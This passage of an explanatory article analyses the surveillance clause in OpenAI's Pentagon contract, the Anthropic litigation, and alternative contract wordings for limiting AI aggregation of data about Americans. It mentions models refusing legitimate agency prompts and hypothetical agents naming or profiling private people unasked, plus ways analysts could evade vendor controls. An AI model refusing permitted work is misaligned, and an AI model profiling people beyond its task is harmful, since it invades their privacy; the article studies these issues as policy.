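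The Intercept asked the Justice Department lawyer who represented the Pentagon whether the clause was in the final agreement. The lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed and executed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, then suggested that the document might be a draft but said he was unsure what it was or why the government had released it. He promised a full explanation, then stopped replying.

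Days after the first confirmation, the Justice Department lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, without giving a definite date. A Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase did not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said the company had never agreed to such language. He said the Pentagon had proposed it in an earlier draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it.

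The accounts could both be accurate if the two sides signed a later text under the same number in February, with the clause removed. This is hard to check because the government blacked out all the text under the same Mission Models heading in the 27 February contract for classified networks, and no corrected version of P00003 appears to have become public by early December.

OpenAI says the department asked for a model that rarely refuses. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". A more innocent reason to want such a model is that refusals can block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the court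 found no sign that the agency thought the limits were malicious. A military user who asks about missiles will meet similar refusals.

A model could have a low overall refusal rate and still have strict limits on surveillance. For example, it could refuse one request in ten thousand and still refuse every request for a private American's home address. But a contract that rewards low refusal rates in general gives the developer a reason to remove refusals wherever it can, and vague refusals that depend on guessing the user's purpose would probably be among the first removed.

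### The price of refusing

Anthropic's case is the only public test of what happens when a company insists on a limit. The department cancelled its contracts and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor. Anthropic told the appeals court in Washington that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. In April the court refused to suspend the designation during the case, calling the possible loss a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

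Anthropic survived and sold shares to the public in November. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) had described it in August as preparing to do so. Judge Lin's ruling gives vendors some protection against punishment for public criticism.

The appeals court's reasoning in September is more worrying for a company that wants to enforce a ban by technical means. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read "supply chain risk" to include the risk that any person might "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Anthropic had said it had no remote switch to turn Claude off, but the judges answered that the company shapes the model's behaviour through training in each new version.

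They did not doubt that Anthropic meant well, but they wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". So the government disregards motive when it judges vendors, but under OpenAI's clause its own compliance depends on motive.

The department's evidence included an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Even if it was, the department's use of it as evidence gives vendors a reason not to ask how the military uses their models.

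OpenAI keeps the right to update its classifiers, and on the majority's reading of the law, a new classifier that blocked a military task could count as denying the product's function. OpenAI would have a better defence than Anthropic did, because the department agreed to OpenAI's arrangement but excluded Anthropic for refusing a term it considered essential. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. If the full court rehears the case and adopts her view, OpenAI's controls will be legally safer.

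### Refusing without going to court

The best argument for OpenAI's approach is that the company may never need to prove a breach. If its software blocks a request, nobody has to find out what the analyst intended or persuade a judge, and the department has to object if it wants the answer. In a working paper, Tillipman (2026) argues that OpenAI's control of its infrastructure may restrict the government more in practice than the terms Anthropic wanted in its contract. In *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, thezvi went further and wrote that the contract terms "ultimately don't matter". On that view, the real safeguards are the safety stack, OpenAI's choice of which model to deliver, and its ability to cut off access.

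A technical control can also be stricter than the clause. OpenAI could stop its models from attaching names or home addresses to nameless records about people in the United States unless the user supplied a legal authority such as a warrant. That would prevent much of the harm in case D, where the analyst's purpose is open to argument. It would also cover case E, in which an agent names a private person without being asked. The clause doesn't cover that case if it is read to require purpose. Instructions to the model prevent such unrequested linking in some tasks but not in others, so OpenAI could add a check on the finished answer.

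This control would sometimes block legitimate work, such as an urgent search for a missing sailor, so OpenAI would need a quick way for cleared staff to approve exceptions. An analyst could also get around it by using OpenAI's model only for the grouping and doing the last step elsewhere, or by giving the whole task to another company's model. The department has agreements with several AI companies and can run openly available models on its own computers. OpenAI could fairly answer that its clause covers only its own system.

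OpenAI can loosen a technical control as easily as it can tighten one. It could do so under pressure from an annoyed customer without amending the contract or telling the public, so only OpenAI and the department would know. OpenAI does not explain in its public account whether its classifiers check answers for names and home addresses or only look for requests that sound like surveillance.

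## What wording would cover aggregation?

OpenAI can loosen its technical controls without telling the public, so the signed wording matters even if the controls work well. Some gaps in that wording need only a definition. The parties could replace "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit" with "this limitation prohibits", and add that analysing data already held counts as surveillance and that a single search can count as tracking. These changes would settle case B, in which an analyst looks for people who attended a rally and then travelled. They would not help in cases C and E, in which a model profiles or names Americans nobody asked about, because the ban would still require intent.

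To cover those cases, the parties could lower the state of mind the rule requires, ban a result, ban an operation, or limit the quantity of data. Legislators and regulators have tried all of these, but mostly on companies. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) leaves national security to the member states, and the US rule on bulk data exempts the government's official business. These laws are useful drafting examples, but they don't show how the wording would work when applied to an army.

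### Lowering the state of mind

The smallest change would keep the structure of OpenAI's clause and replace "intentionally". For example:

> The Department shall not knowingly or recklessly cause the AI system to track, profile or identify a U.S. person. This prohibition covers analysis of data the Department already holds, whether or not the data include names, and a single search can violate it.

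The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) sets an even lower standard. The rule limits when American companies can give buyers linked to six countries, including China and Russia, access to large sets of sensitive data about Americans. It defines "knowingly" to include what a person "reasonably should have known", which the Model Penal Code would call negligence.

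In one of the rule's examples, a firm that supplies a software platform without knowing what data its customer keeps there does not act knowingly when the customer gives a forbidden buyer access. In another, a cloud company that specialises in health data stores encrypted files for a genetics clinic and lets technicians in one of the six countries handle them. That company should have known what the files contained, even though they were encrypted.

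A contract could also borrow the same rule's approach to notice. The Department of Justice publishes the names of barred buyers in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and the rule treats publication as notice to everyone. OpenAI could test how often each model names people unasked and send the figure to the contracting department, and the contract could treat that notice as knowledge. An office using the model then couldn't claim ignorance, even if it left its agents' logs unread.

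The weakness is the word "recklessly". The department could nearly always offer a military justification for the risk, and OpenAI would have to argue that the justification was not good enough.

Under the *purpose limitation* rule in the EU's GDPR, an organisation must specify why it is collecting data and may not later process the data in ways incompatible with that purpose. A regulator can compare the stated purpose with the later use without having to work out what anyone was thinking. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points to a similar American model. Under a 2002 law, data that federal agencies collect for statistics may not be disclosed in a form that identifies someone unless that person consents, and other protections limit some of these datasets to their original purposes.

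Purpose limitation would stop an office that bought phone records to find foreign agents from using them to find union organisers. It would not protect the woman near the naval base, because the model profiled her during the search for agents. The department could also state a purpose as broad as "force protection", which would allow almost any use of the data.

### Banning the result

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act banned AI systems that used subliminal techniques "in order to" distort someone's behaviour in a harmful way. The final text, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, covers systems that have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so a developer cannot escape the ban by showing that it had some other aim. Purpose still matters somewhat, because the ban covers only techniques that are subliminal or "purposefully manipulative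 or deceptive". The distortion must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

European judges have applied similar reasoning to inferences. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of this online, including the names of spouses and partners. Readers can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name, even though the name is not sensitive in itself. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union held, in case C-184/20, that publishing such data therefore counts as processing sensitive data, which the GDPR prohibits with some exceptions. The judges thought that leaving out facts that people can only deduce would undermine the GDPR's protection. They also noted that the published details, combined, could give a particularly detailed picture of someone's private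 life.

In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a dispute between Meta and the German competition authority (case C-252/21). Meta had collected data about its users' visits to other websites and linked the visits to their accounts. The court held that the prohibition applies if the data can reveal sensitive facts about a user or anyone else, whether or not the facts are correct and whether or not the company was trying to learn them. In case C, the other person is the engineer's cousin in Ohio.

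A contract clause along these lines might read:

> Whatever the purpose of a task, the AI system shall not produce or store an answer that (a) puts a name to an unnamed record about a private person in the United States, or (b) states where such a person lives or has been, or that person's associations, finances, religion, politics or health. This ban does not apply if a court order covers the person.

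The clause protects anyone in the United States, including foreign students, because a model can estimate location more easily than citizenship. It covers stored answers because some models put inferences in their recorded reasoning but leave them out of the reply. "Private person" would have to exclude the department's own staff, or the clause would stop a model from helping with the department's payroll.

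A clause that uses "reveals" would cover more than one that uses "states." For example, an AI assistant can give away an illness without mentioning it by asking a hotel for a fridge for medicine. "Reveals" would cover that hint, as would the Court of Justice's reasoning. But a good enough model can infer something from almost any detail about a person, so nobody could say in advance which answers the clause allowed. "States" would let some hints through, but a reviewer could apply it by reading the answer.

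The department would probably object that one unpredictable mistake by an agent could put it in breach. The EU's newest bans suggest a compromise. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, the ban covers systems designed to do this and systems that lack reasonable and effective safeguards when such images are "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible". A surveillance clause could likewise excuse an office that had safeguards in place and deleted the answer as soon as somebody noticed it.

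Just Security also argues for judging government analysis by its outcome, which is that agencies collect and analyse vast quantities of information about Americans, regardless of how they obtained it.

### Banning the operation

An act-based clause would list what the model may not do:

> Without a court order, the AI system shall not (a) search any data using a term that identifies a person in the United States, or (b) match a record that has no name to a named person in the United States. Without the logged approval of a senior official outside the requesting office, it shall not (c) follow a device in the United States from one place to another. These limits apply whatever the user calls the operation.

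The AI system is the subject of this clause, so the clause covers an operation even if an agent chose it without instructions. The wording "shall not be used to match records" would be worse, because a lawyer could read "to" as requiring a purpose.

The AI Act has bans of this kind. It prohibits the use of AI systems that build facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras, whatever the database is for. The police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, and they need approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete everything. A contract could copy this procedure for cases such as the search for a missing sailor.

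American surveillance law has also moved in this direction. Section 215 of the Patriot Act once let the government demand records that were "relevant" to an investigation. The NSA used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, as Just Security recounts, because the FISA Court accepted that the whole collection was relevant. In 2015 Congress responded by requiring a "specific selection term", such as a phone number, for each request. Congress had seen that a court can read a word describing a connection, such as "relevant", much more broadly than one describing an operation.

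The sample clause would miss case C. A summary of the engineer's messages needs no search for an American and may involve no unnamed records, so none of the listed operations takes place. The parties could add *profiling*, which the GDPR defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person such as their health, behaviour or movements. That would probably cover a paragraph about the cousin's debts. But it would also cover much ordinary analysis, and reviewers would have to read the summaries to tell whether profiling had occurred. The list would then lose its main advantage, that reviewers can tell from a computer log whether a listed operation took place.

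### Limiting the quantity

The Department of Justice's rule covers some data in any amount, such as precise locations at listed government sites and records that a seller markets as belonging to government staff. Other sensitive data must be "bulk", and the rule sets a separate threshold for each type:

| Type of data | Rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | 1,000 people |
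| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as an advertising ID with an email address | 100,000 people |

If a dataset mixes types of data, the lowest relevant threshold applies. The count adds together all transactions between the same two parties over the previous 12 months, according to CustomsMobile's reprint of the definition, *§ 202.205*. A seller therefore can't avoid the rule by splitting a file into small parts.

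The thresholds apply "regardless of whether the data is anonymized, pseudonymized, de-identified, or encrypted". The Department of Justice explained that hostile governments could use such data to profile American officials and to find and intimidate activists, journalists and members of marginalised communities, and said that artificial intelligence makes the danger worse. The US government therefore officially accepts that a large file of records without names can threaten the people in it, so it would be hard for the government to argue that "personal or identifiable information" in OpenAI's clause excludes such a file. It could reply that it trusts itself with the data more than it trusts China. That would explain the exemption, but not why the file would stop being identifiable when the government holds it.

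A quantity clause for the Pentagon might read:

> Without the logged approval of a senior official outside the requesting office, the AI system shall not process, in any 12-month period, location records from more than 1,000 devices in the United States, health or financial records of more than 10,000 people there, or other personal records of more than 100,000 people there. The limits apply whether or not the records include names. If a dataset mixes types of records, the lowest limit applies.

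Aggregation can be broad, like a file on a million phones, or deep, like the few records that revealed an employee was job-hunting in the example from Qiao and colleagues. A limit on the number of people would not cover those records, because they concern one person. The parties could instead limit how many kinds of record a model may combine about one individual. But in the same researchers' tests, a model could often draw a sensitive conclusion from two sources, so the limit would have to be one.

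### How the clauses handle the five cases

The table compares the sample clauses with OpenAI's, assuming that a court reads "intentionally" to mean purposely.

| Case | OpenAI's clause | State of mind | Result | Operation | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Profile of a named American | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Only if searching a large file counts as processing all of it |
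| B. Who was at the rally and then travelled | Disputed | Covered | Covered | Needs approval | Needs approval if the file covers more than 1,000 phones |
| C. Summary that also profiles American correspondents | Not covered | Covered once the office knows this happens, or ignores the risk without justification | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| D. Grouping unnamed phone trails near a base | Disputed | Covered | Covered only if the answer shows where individual phones have been | Needs approval | Needs approval if the file covers more than 1,000 phones |
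| E. Agent names a person unasked | Not covered | Covered only if the office ignored a serious known risk without justification | Covered | Covered if it matched an unnamed record | Not covered, unless the database is very large |

The result clause works best and is the only wording that clearly covers the paragraph about the cousin when that paragraph first appears. It allows case D if the model reports only on groups. This is defensible because a count of phones per street harms nobody, but an office might export the groups and identify the people in them with other software.

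The quantity clause is the least effective at covering the cases that intent-based bans miss. It would still be useful as a trigger for closer review, because it is the only clause that applies before the model has extracted any information about anyone.

The operation clause treats cases B and D alike because in both the model follows phones in the United States from one place to another. A senior official would therefore have to decide that tracking phones to protect a base is acceptable and tracking people who attended a rally is not. A model can't make that distinction from the data, and the official would at least leave a record of the decision.

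### What the clauses would cost

Protecting a base is a good reason to analyse phone records. The Department of Justice's rule cites a 2024 investigation in which the magazine WIRED obtained location data from an American broker. The data showed up to 189 phones inside Büchel, a German air base where the United States reportedly stores nuclear weapons, and up to 1,257 at Germany's Grafenwöhr training area. A naval office would want to know what an enemy could buy about its own base. If the same numbers came from sites in the United States, and the limit counted only phones seen on site, the quantity clause would let an office study the first site without approval but not the second.

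Under the result clause, the office could learn that forty phones travel from the base to the same suburb every evening, but not which houses they go to. That is enough to warn sailors about their apps but not to catch a spy, because the office would need a court order to learn where a suspicious phone spends the night, and unusual movements may not persuade a judge. The office would have to find other evidence first, and would sometimes fail. This is the most serious drawback of any of the four clauses, and the FBI predicts a similar one from a warrant rule for searches.

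The result clause would also remove useful facts from summaries of foreign messages. If a foreign target is recruiting the cousin, her debts may be the reason he chose her. A contract could allow summaries that mask her name, as NSA reports normally do, but this would give her little protection because whoever reads the engineer's messages will know who the cousin is.

The quantity clause would be the easiest for users to follow, since a number is either above the limit or below it, but it is hard to draft. CCIA (2024), a technology industry group, complained that the proposed federal definition could cover all bulk personal data, sensitive or not. The final text applies only to "sensitive personal data". A clause without a similar limit would cover the payroll of more than a million troops. The state-of-mind clause would be the hardest to follow, because an analyst would have to guess how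 a court would later weigh the risk against the military need. The federal rule lets companies apply for a licence or ask for an official opinion in advance, with a target of 45 days for licence decisions. An intelligence office would need answers much faster, perhaps from OpenAI's cleared staff.

The operation clause is the easiest to evade by renaming. The FBI's participants filter let agents search for Americans for years without anyone counting it as a search, and a customer could call matching "entity resolution" or "data cleaning". The last sentence of the sample clause is meant to prevent this, but someone still has to decide what the model actually did. The department could get around the quantity clause by spreading a file across several offices, unless the limit covered the whole department. Renaming would help least under the result clause, because the name of the task doesn't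 change whether the output contains a home address.

OpenAI could best verify compliance with the result clause, because it can check finished answers automatically. It could also see many of an agent's operations and count the devices in an uploaded file, but it could not see anyone's state of mind.

All of this assumes that the work passes through OpenAI's system. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, a platform that the software company Palantir owns and the military uses to choose targets. It holds data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web, and its tools include language models from companies such as OpenAI. If another tool on a platform like this matched phone trails to names before the model received them, OpenAI would see only a list of named people and could not count the devices. The department would have complied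 with the operation clause, because the AI system matched nothing. The result clause would apply only if the model's own answer stated one of the listed facts.

The best contract would probably combine several of these clauses. It could keep OpenAI's existing ban to cover analysts who set out to profile someone, add the result clause for answers that the company can check, and require approval for following devices or processing large files. The state-of-mind clause would then matter mainly in a dispute over whether the department had safeguards running. This would be more complicated than a one-sentence rule, but the department already handles similarly complex rules for Section 702 data.

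### Who should write the rule?

Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, would reject most of these clauses, however well OpenAI drafted them. He has said that the rules of the US military cannot be "in the hands of one private company". A vendor's executives answer to shareholders, and voters can't remove them if they forbid something the country needs. The result clause, for example, would stop a lawful search for spies.

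The objection is strongest against a company that changes its restrictions on its own, for example by updating a classifier. It is weaker against a clause that the department negotiates and signs, since the department is then limiting itself and can buy elsewhere if it dislikes the terms. But switching vendors is not always easy. Toh and Mullins wrote in October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude. They conclude that the government should rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee key parts of its AI systems, especially the data, so that it depends less on vendors.

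The department also makes policy through contracts, without a vote. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) points out that because the department is the federal government's largest technology buyer, its requirements can become de facto rules and spread beyond military systems. When Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" terms into every AI contract, he settled a question that Congress had not debated. Letting one official decide in a memo what a model may infer about Americans is only somewhat more democratic than letting a company decide it.

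That is one reason to leave the question to Congress. In her March injunction, Judge Lin wrote that the disputes over surveillance and lawful use were "not for this Court to answer in this litigation". The Cato Institute agrees, and argues that officials should not settle them either. It wants Congress to restrict what agencies may do with data they hold, stop them from buying bulk data through brokers, reform Section 702 and set approval procedures for using the technology. Tillipman, the procurement law specialist, calls regulation by contract "flexible yet profoundly inadequate".

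A statute also has practical advantages. A contract binds one company, and the department has agreements with at least eight. If OpenAI adopted the result clause and the others did not, an analyst could take the same file to a more permissive model. Terms can also vary with how an agency buys AI because, as Washington Technology explains, each purchasing method divides rights differently between the government and the company. A statute could cover every office and every tool, including Palantir's, and could give the people in the files a right to sue.

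But Congress has been slow, and its main proposals would not solve this problem. The pending purchase bills would stop some files from reaching the government, but they would not set rules for using AI models on messages collected under Section 702. A bipartisan Senate bill from October would make the secretary of defence create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The reports might reveal how offices use the models, but the guidance would not be binding.

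Better contracts are available now. The department accepted OpenAI's March amendment within days of the first deal, while a bill to restrict data purchases has still not become law, though the House passed a version in 2024. Contract wording could also give Congress a model, with evidence from real use about how often a check on home addresses blocks legitimate work. But lawmakers may treat a company's promise as a solution and stop looking for one. That risk is greater when the promise is vague, because no one can report a violation of a clause that never clearly applies.
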